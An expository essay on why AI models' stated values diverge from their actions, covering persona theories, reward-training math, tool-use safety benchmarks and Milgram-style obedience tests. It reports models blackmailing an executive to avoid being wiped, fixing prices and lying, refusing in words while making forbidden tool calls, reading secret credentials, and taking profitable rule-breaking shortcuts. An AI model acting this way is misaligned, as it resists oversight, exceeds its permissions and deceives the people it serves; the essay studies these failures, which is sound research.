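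They illustrate this with the game of Twenty Questions. A user asks the model to think of an object and then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the model only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, is told the object and then regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits. A base model's stated values may work the same way. When a user asks whether it would return a lost wallet, it gives an answer that suits the conversation, and it could answer differently in the next one.

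Shanahan and colleagues take the idea of the model as a simulator of characters from a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, which compares the model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, but we attribute the result to the student. Andreas (2022) takes a similar position on beliefs in *Language Models as Agent Models*. Because the people who write a model's training text hold incompatible beliefs, he sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe anything about a given proposition. Only the individual writers it models in a particular context have beliefs. If the same is true of values, a base model has no values of its own to act against.

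### Two consistent characters

Suppose a model can produce only two characters. The honest one always says he would return a lost wallet, and always does. The thief always says he would keep it, and always does. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the model produces the honest character 90% of the time in questionnaires and 60% of the time in scenes that require action.

| | Questionnaire | Action scene |
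|---|---|---|
| Honest character appears | 90% | 60% |
| Thief appears | 10% | 40% |
| Output favors returning the wallet | 90% | 60% |

A researcher who sees only the last row finds a gap of 30 points, although neither character has a gap at all.

Characters may also have gaps of their own. For a character c, let S be the share of direct questions in which he says he would return the wallet, and A the share of scenes in which he returns it. The gap in the output then splits into two parts:

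gap = Σ_c P(c | question) × (S_c − A_c) + Σ_c [P(c | question) − P(c | scene)] × A_c

The term before the plus sign adds up the characters' own gaps between what they say and what they do. The term after it comes from the change of cast between questionnaire and scene. In the example, the characters' own gaps are zero, and the change of cast contributes 0.30 × 1, which is all 30 points. Suppose instead that the honest character always says he would return the wallet but does so in only 80% of the scenes he appears in. The output then favors returning it in 90% of questionnaires and 48% of scenes (0.60 × 0.80). Of the 42-point gap, 18 points come from his own lapses (0.90 × 0.20) and 24 from the change of cast (0.30 × 0.80).

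Researchers can therefore test the argument by holding the character fixed across the questionnaire and the scene. The part of the gap that comes from switching characters must then disappear. The gap is zero if the original honest character is used in both, and 20 points if the weakened one is. Holding the weakened character steadier will not remove those 20 points.

Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles, each a string of statements by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He didn't tell the network who wrote what. The network's articles contradicted one another, but 64% of them fitted an author who believed only one of the two sets. Andreas could identify the type of author with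 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at an article's fifth token. When he set the starting state to the average for authors who believed the first set, 89% of the output fitted those authors, and the rest fitted only authors who believed both.

The toy model shows that a network tracking coherent authors can produce contradictory outputs, and that fixing the author removes most of the contradiction. The result is this clear because the example's two characters are unusually consistent. Fixing an author who believed both sets would leave the contradictions in place, because they are his own. Human writers are often inconsistent in this way. Many people who intend to exercise fail to do so, and a model that plays one of them accurately will also fail to exercise.

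Some evidence suggests that the speaker a prompt implies also affects what full-sized models say. Andreas discusses an experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), who asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully, raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained facts about the test questions. However, 42% of the answers were still untruthful with the Professor Smith prompt, and the experiment tested only what models say, not what they do.

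The same test could be run on say-do gaps, but the prompt should give the character a job, a home town and a way of talking, and leave out his morals. If the prompt describes him as honest, the model may return the wallet because it has read an instruction to be honest. The same doubt applied to the travel product whose brand valued animals. Putting the question and the scene in one conversation would help the model stay in character, but it could then see its earlier answer and simply match it. Researchers should also test a thief, keeping the character the same throughout. If the gap comes from the model playing different characters when it answers and when it acts, the model playing the thief should keep the wallet and also say that he would.

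Shanahan and colleagues suggest another check, designed to detect deception. A model that is making things up will give widely different answers when a user regenerates its reply. A model playing a deceiver may give the same false answer every time in one conversation, but it has to change the lie to suit the listener. In their example, a crooked car dealer played by a model misleads one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows. A user who poses as both buyers can detect the deception.

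In the wallet example, about one in ten regenerated questionnaire answers should come from the thief and admit to keeping wallets. A single hypocrite who always professes honesty would never admit this. The check fails if questionnaires always elicit the honest character and scenes always elicit the thief, because the output would then look the same as the hypocrite's. Only holding the character fixed can distinguish the two cases.

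### When the output does something

Shanahan and colleagues raise the main objection to their own view. An assistant that can send email or use a bank account acts through its output, and a user who has sent real money to a real account will not be comforted to learn that the assistant was only playing a part. Similarly, a 30-point gap between what a model says and does results in the same number of missing wallets whether the model switches between characters or plays one hypocritical character.

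The cause of the gap still affects how developers can close it. If the model plays different characters in different contexts, they need to keep it in one character. But that will preserve the gap if the character himself doesn't do as he says.

Shanahan and colleagues also limit their claim to base models. After further training, they write, the distinction between the simulator and its characters "may start to break down". A later reviewer of Yudkowsky's post writes that by 2024 developers were also training models on synthetic data and human feedback, so the question of what a pure predictor of human text could do had become academic. Shanahan's and Yudkowsky's arguments are therefore weakest for the models that most people use.

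### The assistant as a selected character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The three work at Anthropic and credit the idea to Andreas, Shanahan and colleagues, and others. They think it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a story. If they are right, one can no longer defend a deployed assistant by saying that its contradictions belong to other people, because researchers can compare the words and acts of a single character.

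Part of the evidence comes from what models learn beyond their training examples. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues argue that a character who slips security holes into someone's program without being asked is probably malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character in general. When users in the training examples ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer evidence of malice, and the wider change does not occur.

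In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on statements that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When told it was Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Here a description of a character was enough to change how the model played that character.

Evidence from inside the networks also supports the idea that the Assistant is built from the same materials as the other characters. Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 that certain internal features respond to secretive, sarcastic or flattering people in pretraining text, and that strengthening one of these features makes the Assistant behave that way too. But Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training created, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

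A model that settles on one character can still be inconsistent. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologized and reversed its answer. They suspect the model predicts that the Assistant will answer "no" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like tricks, but also that the Assistant will be knowledgeable. They compare this to an actor given inconsistent stage directions. A say-do gap could arise in the same way if some training examples have the Assistant profess a value and others have it do something else.

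This explanation makes the theory hard to test, because behavior that suits a recognizable character counts as evidence for it, while behavior that doesn't can be explained as a poor portrayal of one. Marks and colleagues say that output serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against the theory, but it is hard to tell such output from a poor portrayal by looking at a single contradictory answer. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the Assistant character accounts for. In a business simulation with instructions to maximize profit, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations. Marks and colleagues leave open whether such goal-seeking always comes from the Assistant or could come from elsewhere in the network.

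An online forum post, *LLMs roleplay characters*, claims that the major developers other than Anthropic make essentially no effort to give the Assistant a consistent, coherent character. This is hard to check from outside, but if it is true, developers may have given the assistants most people talk to conflicting directions without anyone noticing.

### How firmly the character holds

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how well three open models stay in the Assistant's character. They recorded the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B as each model played 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and as it answered as itself. The difference between the two gave them a line, with the Assistant near one end and characters such as ghosts and hermits towards the other. They could then locate the model on this line at any moment in a conversation.

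Lu and colleagues also pushed two base models towards the Assistant's end of the line, and the models then wrote more often from the point of view of helpful professionals such as therapists and consultants. This fits the idea that the Assistant comes from human characters in the pretraining text. Nobody in these studies measured whether it also inherits these professionals' lapses.

To see whether the Assistant character lasts, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position. Technical questions and requests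 for a definite piece of work kept models near the Assistant, while pressing them to reflect on their own workings or confiding in them about emotional troubles moved them away.

These results complicate any comparison of stated and enacted values. If a researcher presses a model about what it really values and then gives it a program to fix, one character may answer the questions and another may fix the program. In the wallet example the better character filled in the questionnaire, but here the Assistant would do the work and something less like it would answer the questions. This is an inference, because Lu and colleagues did not measure stated values, and an ordinary survey question is much milder than the messages that caused the most drift.

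The change of character can have large effects on behavior. When the models received harmful requests with no role to play, 0.5% to 4.5% of their answers were harmful. When the prompt also told them to play someone likely to comply, 65.3% to 88.5% were. Lu and colleagues then tried keeping two of the models near the Assistant by correcting their internal activity whenever it fell below its usual range on the line. This cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without reducing the models' scores on four tests of ability.

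Of all the experiments on full-sized models, this one comes closest to holding the character constant, and it suggests that much of the difference in behavior comes from the model playing a different character. The difference that remains after the correction is harder to interpret. It could mean that the Assistant itself gives some harmful answers, or that the correction didn't hold the character completely constant. The second explanation is plausible because the line measures only how far a character is from the Assistant. Angels and demons are about equally far away, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers than one playing an angel.

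### Predicting other people and acting for them

The argument from prediction holds when someone asks a model about other people. A model that estimates how LaPiere's hotels would behave should predict both the refusals by letter and the welcome at the front desk, and its forecast would be less accurate if it understated the gap between them. The argument also holds when a novelist asks a model to write a man who means to stop drinking and doesn't.

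This view fails when someone asks the model to act. Suppose a model runs a hotel's booking system, tells a guest that everyone is welcome, and then declines her reservation. The welcome and the refusal may have come from different characters, or from one character with conflicting directions. Either way, the same system welcomed her and then refused her a room.

The wording of the request doesn't always show which of these cases applies. A hotel chain's software might prompt a model to predict what a typical clerk would do with each booking, and then carry out the prediction. The predictions may all be correct, but they also decide who gets a room, so the hotel refuses any guest a typical clerk would have refused.

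## The view that post-training creates the gap

A third view holds that post-training causes the say-do gap by training models more in talking than in acting. Post-training mostly rewards answers that raters approve of in conversation, so it changes what a model says about its values far more than what it does with software tools or over a long task. For example, the hotel assistant that welcomes a guest and then declines her reservation may have had a great deal of training in talking to guests and very little in handling bookings. Rewards for finishing tasks may even push a model's conduct away from its stated values.

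A rater who reads a chat can see whether the model speaks up for honesty, and has little reason to mark it down for doing so, but can't see whether it would alter a figure forty steps into an accounting job. On this view, post-training could create a gap between an assistant's words and acts even if the training text contained no hypocrisy and the base model's words and acts matched perfectly.

### How reward training shifts probabilities

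Reward training changes the probabilities of answers that the model could already give. In the standard version, developers look for the probabilities that earn the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. A number called β sets the weight of the penalty. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, proves that this problem has exactly one best solution:

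new P(answer) = old P(answer) × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The exponential appears because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. At the best solution, that logarithm equals the reward divided by β, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. When β is small, the reward outweighs the penalty, and the model gives the best-rewarded answers nearly every time, so its answers vary less.

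With only two possible answers, Z cancels out. The odds of one answer against the other are multiplied by exp(difference in reward / β), so their logarithm (the log-odds) rises by the difference in reward divided by β.

Suppose a base model endorses helping a stranger in 60% of its answers to a direct question, and helps in 40% of the scenes where it can act. Suppose also that post-training raises the log-odds of endorsing help by 2 and of helping by 0.3. These numbers are invented.

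| | Before | Odds multiplied by | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses helping | 60% | 7.39 | 92% |
| Helps | 40% | 1.35 | 47% |
| Gap | 20 points | | 44 points |

The model now says it would help more often and also helps more often, but the gap between the two has more than doubled. If the log-odds of helping had risen by 2, as they did for saying it would help, the model would help 83% of the time and the gap would shrink to 9 points. If rewards for finishing other work had instead lowered the log-odds of helping by 0.3, the model would help 33% of the time and the gap would be 59 points.

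The formula applies to each prompt separately, so it gives new probabilities only for the prompts that developers train on. If training consists of conversations, the 0.3 for action is spillover, which depends on how the network generalizes. The argument therefore rests on the empirical claim that training on talk spills over only weakly into action. Fan also cautions that the training methods developers use only approximate the formula.

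Training can make a model profess kindness more often even if no rater cares about kindness as such. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes a related case, in which training on raters' preferences makes models agree with users more. It shows that, to a first approximation, training increases agreement if the original model's answers that agree with the user get more reward on average than its other answers, and reduces it if they get less. The same reasoning applies to professed values, so a model will profess kindness more often after training if its kind-sounding answers already get more reward on average.

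*Value Drifts* (2025) traces the values that models express over the course of post-training. One base model was neutral on immigration, and its final version was more supportive. But after a model had learned from example answers, the preference data gave only a weak signal for changing its values further when the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. Some of what an assistant says about its values may therefore come from the example answers, so the case for this view shouldn't rest on raters alone.

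### Refusing in words and acting with tools

The most direct evidence of weak spillover comes from requests that a model should refuse. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each to five open models in matched versions. One version was an ordinary chat message. Another gave the model tools, such as one that places trades or changes a student's grade. A program checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as filling in a required approval field with "skip_approval".

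In chat, the models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests. When the same models had tools, 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat still led to a forbidden action. Qwen3-14B had the widest gap. It took a forbidden action on 54% of all the harmful requests and on 52% of those it had refused in chat, so its refusals in chat barely predicted what it did with tools. Command R 7B had the narrowest gap, mainly because it rarely used tools. It called one on 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

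Gupta and colleagues also found that a pattern of activity inside the networks associated with refusing was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool rather than by leading it to a safer call. This fits the idea that chat training teaches a habit of refusing that tool use only partly triggers. However, the two versions of each request had the same intent but different wording. The chat version never mentioned tools, while the other included instructions on which tools to use, which may account for some of the difference.

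Models can also say one thing and do another within a single task. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on attempts to obtain protected records. Even when instructed to check that each action was authorized, the models refused in words while making a forbidden tool call in 219 cases, about 5% of the total. Nearly half of those cases were legal ones, where mentions of privilege and confidentiality reliably produced a refusal in the text. When the instructions encouraged tool use instead, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's.

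Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the model's last message after it had finished using tools, so a model may have opened a file, seen its contents and then declined to share them. One of Claude's failures is harder to excuse. In its reasoning, it recognized a request as an attempt to get around its rules and resolved to follow proper security practice. It then tried to read four secret credentials, on the grounds that the system's access controls would decide whether the user had permission.

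*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that safety training applies to the text a model generates and does not directly govern its tool calls. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments can confirm it. They tested finished assistants, which would behave the same way if their willingness to act badly had existed before safety training.

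### When the reward is for finishing

Developers also train models on tasks and reward them for the work done by the end, so breaking a rule earns more reward if it gets more done. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) studies this incentive with jobs that an agent can always complete within the rules, though some forbidden shortcuts earn more than any permitted strategy. Training on the task reward improved the agents' verified work when they had full authorization, but it also led to more profitable violations when their authorization was restricted.

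A reward can also lead to violations less directly. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports that training assistants to answer questions by searching the web made them less safe, with one harmful search leading to more. Penalizing searches that moved in a harmful direction restored the original level of safety within 200 training steps and left the models' ordinary question-answering intact. In this case at least, the models became less safe because the original reward lacked such a penalty.

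Post-training sometimes worsens what a model does without much changing what it says. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) covers models that developers first trained to have a particular character and then rewarded for complying with some requests they would otherwise refuse. Afterward, every model took harmful actions more often in a test with tools. On a test of lying, the character-trained models barely changed, while one model without the character training got worse. The post-training view predicts this pattern, though a test of lying isn't a survey of values.

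Other results go against this view. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers gave models reward training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training. During this training, the models' scores improved on every conversational test of good behavior except one about blackmail. Task rewards therefore do not always make models behave worse, and their effect may depend on whether forbidden shortcuts earn reward.

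### Whether training in talk can change conduct

Anthropic has tried to trace blackmail by its own models to a stage of training. In the test, a model with access to a company's email reads that it is about to be wiped and that an executive who could prevent this is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic considered two main explanations. The rewards used in post-training might have accidentally encouraged the behavior, or it might have come from the pretrained model and persisted through post-training.

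Anthropic now believes that the blackmail came largely from the pretrained model and that post-training did too little to discourage it. When it trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of their alignment training consisted of conversations without tools. Anthropic repeated a scaled-down version of that training on a smaller model, and the rate of misconduct fell slightly and then leveled off. The rate should have risen if the rewards had been encouraging blackmail. In a related test about sabotaging research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Anthropic suspects that the model treats such a scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as AIs do in fiction.

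This result can support both views. Conversational training made the models behave well in conversation but left their behavior with tools close to what it was after pretraining, so post-training widened the gap between the two. In the invented example, this would be a model whose log-odds rose by 2 for speech and by almost nothing for action. But the blackmail itself came from pretraining.

The remedies that worked are harder to reconcile with this view. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turns down temptations much like those in the test, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in new transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with some 85 million tokens of such data. Training on the chats in which the model advises someone else on an ethical dilemma worked as well with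 3 million tokens.

Training on conversations can evidently change what a model does with tools, provided the conversations contain the right reasoning. If it changed only how the model talks, those chats should have had almost no effect on its actions. The quality of the chats mattered a great deal, since the rate of misconduct was 19% without the last step, in which the researchers had Claude rewrite each reply to match the company's constitution more closely. The weak spillover is specific to particular training data, and the 0.3 in the example could be much larger with different data.

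Anthropic also tried training models on documents before training them in conversation. Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs together reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reward training aimed at harmlessness. But after this kind of training, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that a model can learn a description of its values without fully applying it to itself.

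A smaller experiment tests the post-training view more directly. The researchers took training conversations that contained harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model never needed to use. The model's conduct on the tests improved faster than it did with the plain conversations. The effect was small, but it is what one would expect if part of the gap comes from training that did not resemble work tasks.

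### The travel agent

Brazilek and colleagues, whose benchmark has models book trips for users who never mention animal welfare, offer the other side a comparison with human tourists. They cite research by Moorhouse and others, and by Carol Kline, one of their own team, finding that tourists say in surveys that they care about animal welfare and then choose attractions that harm animals. They suggest that AI agents trained on human data "may inherit this gap".

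A request for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville returned seven options, two of them harmful: a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls. The researchers ran each scenario with the original listing, with the prices rearranged, with the ratings rearranged and with the order of the options reversed. They ran each of these four versions three times, for a total of 156 bookings or refusals per model. A program scored the ticket bought and counted a refusal as avoiding harm.

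GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did worst, avoiding harm 19% of the time, far below chance. Because the harmful option always matched the request best, an agent that only tried to please the user would book the bullfight even if it had no preference for cruelty. Either rewards for doing what users ask or imitation of human travel agents would produce this behavior. Brazilek and colleagues had no figures for what human agents book in the same scenarios, but planned to collect them.

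The travel study also measured only what the models do. Finding a say-do gap would require asking the same ten models what they think of bullfights and camel rides. Other benchmarks ask models about animals, but the travel study doesn't compare those answers with the bookings, so its comparison with tourists only suggests where to look for a gap.

Conduct changed easily in the second condition, in which the travel company's brand valued animals. The gain averaged 48 points across the ten models. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 64.7% to 94%, a rise of about 2.1 in log-odds. A short description of a company moved the model's bookings as much as all of post-training moves speech in the invented example.

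Brazilek and colleagues cite Anthropic's work as evidence that alignment learned from conversations does not carry over to new settings, while alignment learned from synthetic documents does. That contrast is too simple, because the advice data that nearly eliminated misconduct in Anthropic's tests consisted of conversations.

### What the base model brings

Defenders of the inheritance view can accept almost all of this. Post-training can widen a gap that began in pretraining, so a larger gap afterwards does not show where it started. The formula also supports their view, because it multiplies the base model's probabilities rather than replacing them. According to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), this kind of training "preserves the base policy while exponentially tilting it by the reward". An answer that has zero probability under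 the base model therefore still has zero probability after training, however large its reward.

In log-odds, the two contributions add. The base model in the example starts with a gap of 0.81 between speech and action, and post-training adds 1.7 (the difference between shifts of 2 and 0.3), for a total of 2.51. About a third of the final gap existed before post-training. This is hard to see in the percentages because the same log-odds shift moves a probability near 50% much further than one near 90%.

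Evidence also suggests that the documents a model is trained on before post-training affect what it learns from post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values their developers intended, then on examples of aligned behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the documents. Tice and colleagues had found that documents about AIs change a base model's choices before any post-training.

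But the effect of training on such documents doesn't always last. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar in size to its o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs that Tice and colleagues had published, about 340 million tokens. A second copy got the same amount of text about AIs behaving badly, and a third got none. After reward training in mathematics and coding, the copies still differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On tests that required them to act, their average scores were indistinguishable, and the amount of reward training mattered more than the documents. The experiment left out safety training, and its documents were about fictional AIs rather than the model's own character. These differences may be why Anthropic's documents had a more lasting effect. The result still counts against the idea that pretraining text determines how an assistant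 will act.

The gap measured in a finished assistant doesn't show how much of it came from post-training. Suppose researchers find that an assistant endorses helping 92% of the time and helps 67% of the time. Its base model may have had no gap, with 60% on both. Post-training would then have created the whole 25-point gap by raising the log-odds of endorsing by 2 and of helping by 0.3. Or the base model may have endorsed helping 60% of the time and helped 40% of the time. Post-training would then have added only 5 points to an existing 20-point gap, by raising the log-odds of endorsing by 2 and of helping by 1.1. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to measure the base model's own answers and choices.

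## Whether simulated obedience and conformity experiments reproduce human conduct or recall it

Comparing an assistant with its base model can show when its say-do gap arose, but not whether the gap resembles the human one. To test that, researchers need situations in which human behavior is already known, such as social psychology experiments. Since 2023, several teams have run the field's most famous experiments on language models, especially Stanley Milgram's obedience study, published in 1963. Some models give the electric shocks, as most of Milgram's participants did, but they may only be reproducing accounts of the study from their training data.

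### What people say they would do

Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 for what he told them was a study of memory. Each man acted as a teacher and was told to punish a learner's mistakes with electric shocks. The control panel had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, with labels running from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The learner was in on the plan and received no shocks. When a teacher balked, the experimenter used set phrases such as "The experiment requires that you continue." *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which uses the study as a lesson about manipulation, reports that all 40 men went to at least 300 volts and 26 of them (65%) went to 450.

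Before the experiment, Milgram described the set-up to 14 psychology students at Yale, who guessed that between 0 and 3% of people would reach the last switch. His colleagues thought that few people, if any, would go beyond "Very Strong Shock", a label that ends at 240 volts, but all 40 men in the experiment did.

Those were guesses about other people, but a say-do gap depends on what people say about themselves. Most people are convinced that they would resist in an experiment like Milgram's, according to Acento's *Las lecciones del estudio Milgram*, a Spanish-language feature on the study and its successors. In one of those successors, a partial replication with a lower top voltage, 90% of the participants obeyed to the end. The people who say they would resist are mostly not the people who took part, so this evidence is weaker than a study that compares what the same people say and do.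 Still, people at a shock generator clearly behave worse than people say they would, whereas LaPiere's hoteliers behaved better than they said they would.

The famous 65% obedience rate comes from one version of Milgram's experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6% continued to the final shock. The rate depended on eight features of the situation, including how directive the experimenter was, how far away he was, and how close the learner was to the teacher. Newer replications stop early to spare the participants. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* reports that 70% went past 150 volts in Jerry Burger's replication, against 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version, a difference that chance could explain.

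"Obedience" may also be the wrong word for what Milgram's participants did. Of the experimenter's four prods, only the last ("You have no other choice, you must go on") was a direct order, and the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam point out that nobody continued after hearing it. Robbins writes in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that participants "obeyed everything except orders". A model that gives the shocks because it is ordered to would therefore be doing something Milgram's participants did not do.

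### Simulated subjects

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, tested whether GPT models could stand in for a sample of participants. Their program wrote a document that read like a record of one participant's part in a study on memory and learning. The model supplied the participant's next action, rather than being asked what it would do, and the program then wrote what followed. Changing the surname or title (Mr, Ms or Mx) produced another participant. In a sample record, Ms. Wagner reaches 315 volts, hears the learner pounding on the wall and asks the experimenter what to do. He tells her to treat silence as a wrong answer, and she pushes the red stop button.

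Some experiments allow only a few answers, such as accepting or rejecting an offer of money. For these, Aher and colleagues took the probabilities straight from the model:

share giving answer i = P(answer i | prompt) / Z

Aher and colleagues define the validity rate, Z, as the total probability that the model gives to all the allowed answers. If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, Z is 0.90, and 60% (0.54/0.90) of the simulated participants accept. Aher and colleagues reworded their prompts until Z came close to 1, and only then ran the experiment on a large sample. This kept them from choosing, even by accident, the wording that gave the result they hoped for.

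The larger models simulated Milgram's study more faithfully, and the largest replicated his finding. Aher and colleagues write that a model's training data should ideally contain nothing about the experiment, since otherwise the model may simply repeat the results, but that nobody can guarantee this for a model someone else trained on an enormous body of text. The presence of a test experiment and its results in the training text is called contamination.

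To guard against memorization, the researchers wrote a new scenario of destructive obedience, similar to Milgram's but with different details. This helps if a model has memorized details such as the shock generator. It helps much less if the model has learned the plot from hundreds of retellings, in which someone in authority asks for a little more harm each time and an ordinary person goes along with it. That plot fits any scenario written to resemble Milgram's.

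Another experiment by Aher and colleagues gives a reason to take the worry seriously. Crowds often estimate quantities well because individual errors cancel out, and the researchers tried to reproduce this effect with general-knowledge questions. With newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to obscure questions, such as the melting point of aluminum (660 °C). The researchers call this the hyper-accuracy distortion. Older GPT models seemed not to have it, and the researchers suspect that training for truthfulness is responsible. They also had GPT-4 write a story about a five-year-old who wonders how long a drive to the moon would take. She works it out on her fingers and toes as 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

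People simulated by a language model can draw on what the model knows. If a simulated participant knows the melting point of aluminum because the model does, he might also give the 450-volt shock in a simulated Milgram experiment because the model knows that most participants in the original experiment did.

### Models in the teacher's seat

Ms. Wagner is a character, so if a model only predicts people, her conduct is a prediction of what a person would do. Two replications from 2026 made the model itself the teacher. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) gave 11 open models a panel of 12 numbered buttons and scripted the experimenter's and learner's messages. The model had to state whether it pressed the button or refused, and could then comment freely. The experimenter responded to refusals with up to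 five prods per run, and the run ended if the model still refused after the last.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy varied whether the model's earlier comments stayed in its view, whether the final prod was Milgram's or a threat to shut the model down, and whether the model decided every press or a program filled in every other one. They ran each model 30 times in each of the eight resulting conditions, for a total of 2,640 runs.

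The reported finding that most models reached or approached the final shock level is true of each model's worst run. Ten of the 11 models, all except Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, pressed the last button at least once in 240 attempts. But models gave the final shock in only 800 of the 2,640 runs (30%). In the condition closest to Milgram's, where models kept their comments, faced no threat and made every press themselves, they gave it in 65 of 330 runs (20%), compared with 65% of Milgram's 40 men. Three models account for 63 of those 65 runs, and six never reached the last button in this condition.

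The table gives some of the results in that condition. The first column excludes runs in which the model never refused.

| Model | Button at first refusal (average) | Highest button pressed (average) | Runs that reached button 12, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 8.5 | 10.8 | 20 |
| Gemma 3n | 9.7 | 10.4 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 0 |
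| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

The models obeyed in two different ways. LFM2, a model from Liquid AI, typically refused around the ninth button and then, after a prod or two, pressed nearly all the rest. Google's Gemma 3n pressed all 12 buttons without objecting in half of its runs, but when it did refuse, it never gave way. Obeying without objection may be worse conduct, but it is not a say-do gap. Most of the remaining models stopped at or just after the button they first refused. So in the version most like Milgram's, mainly LFM2 and gpt-oss-20B protested and then complied. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that some refusals by the gpt-oss models went unrecorded, so the counts for those models may be too high.

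Pihlakas and Dagohoy compare the models to Milgram's participants for a different reason, that both comply while expressing distress. Their transcripts contain such expressions, but the researchers have not counted them or tested any of the differences between models or conditions for statistical significance.

In a simulated obedience experiment, DeepSeek-V3 gave the final shock in none of 30 runs when it could see its own earlier comments, but in 18 of 30 when the software removed them and left only the record of presses and refusals. Pihlakas and Dagohoy propose that a long row of presses makes another press the most likely next piece of text, whatever the press now means. If they are right, the model only superficially resembles a person who has gone too far to stop, because the cause would be repetition in the prompt and not anything the model absorbed from human text. They have not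 yet tested this by hiding the earlier presses.

The other replication comes from a team that includes Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa. In the CTech interview *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, he describes giving Milgram's scenario to AI agents built on two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Kimi. The agents did not learn that it was a simulation. His team repeated the experiment 80 times, and 79% of the agents went to 450 volts. If 80 is the total number of runs, that is 63 of them, and chance alone could explain the difference from Milgram's 26 of 40. The interview gives no separate figures for each model, so it is unclear whether the Kimi agents behaved differently from the Kimi model in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's experiment, which never pressed the last button.

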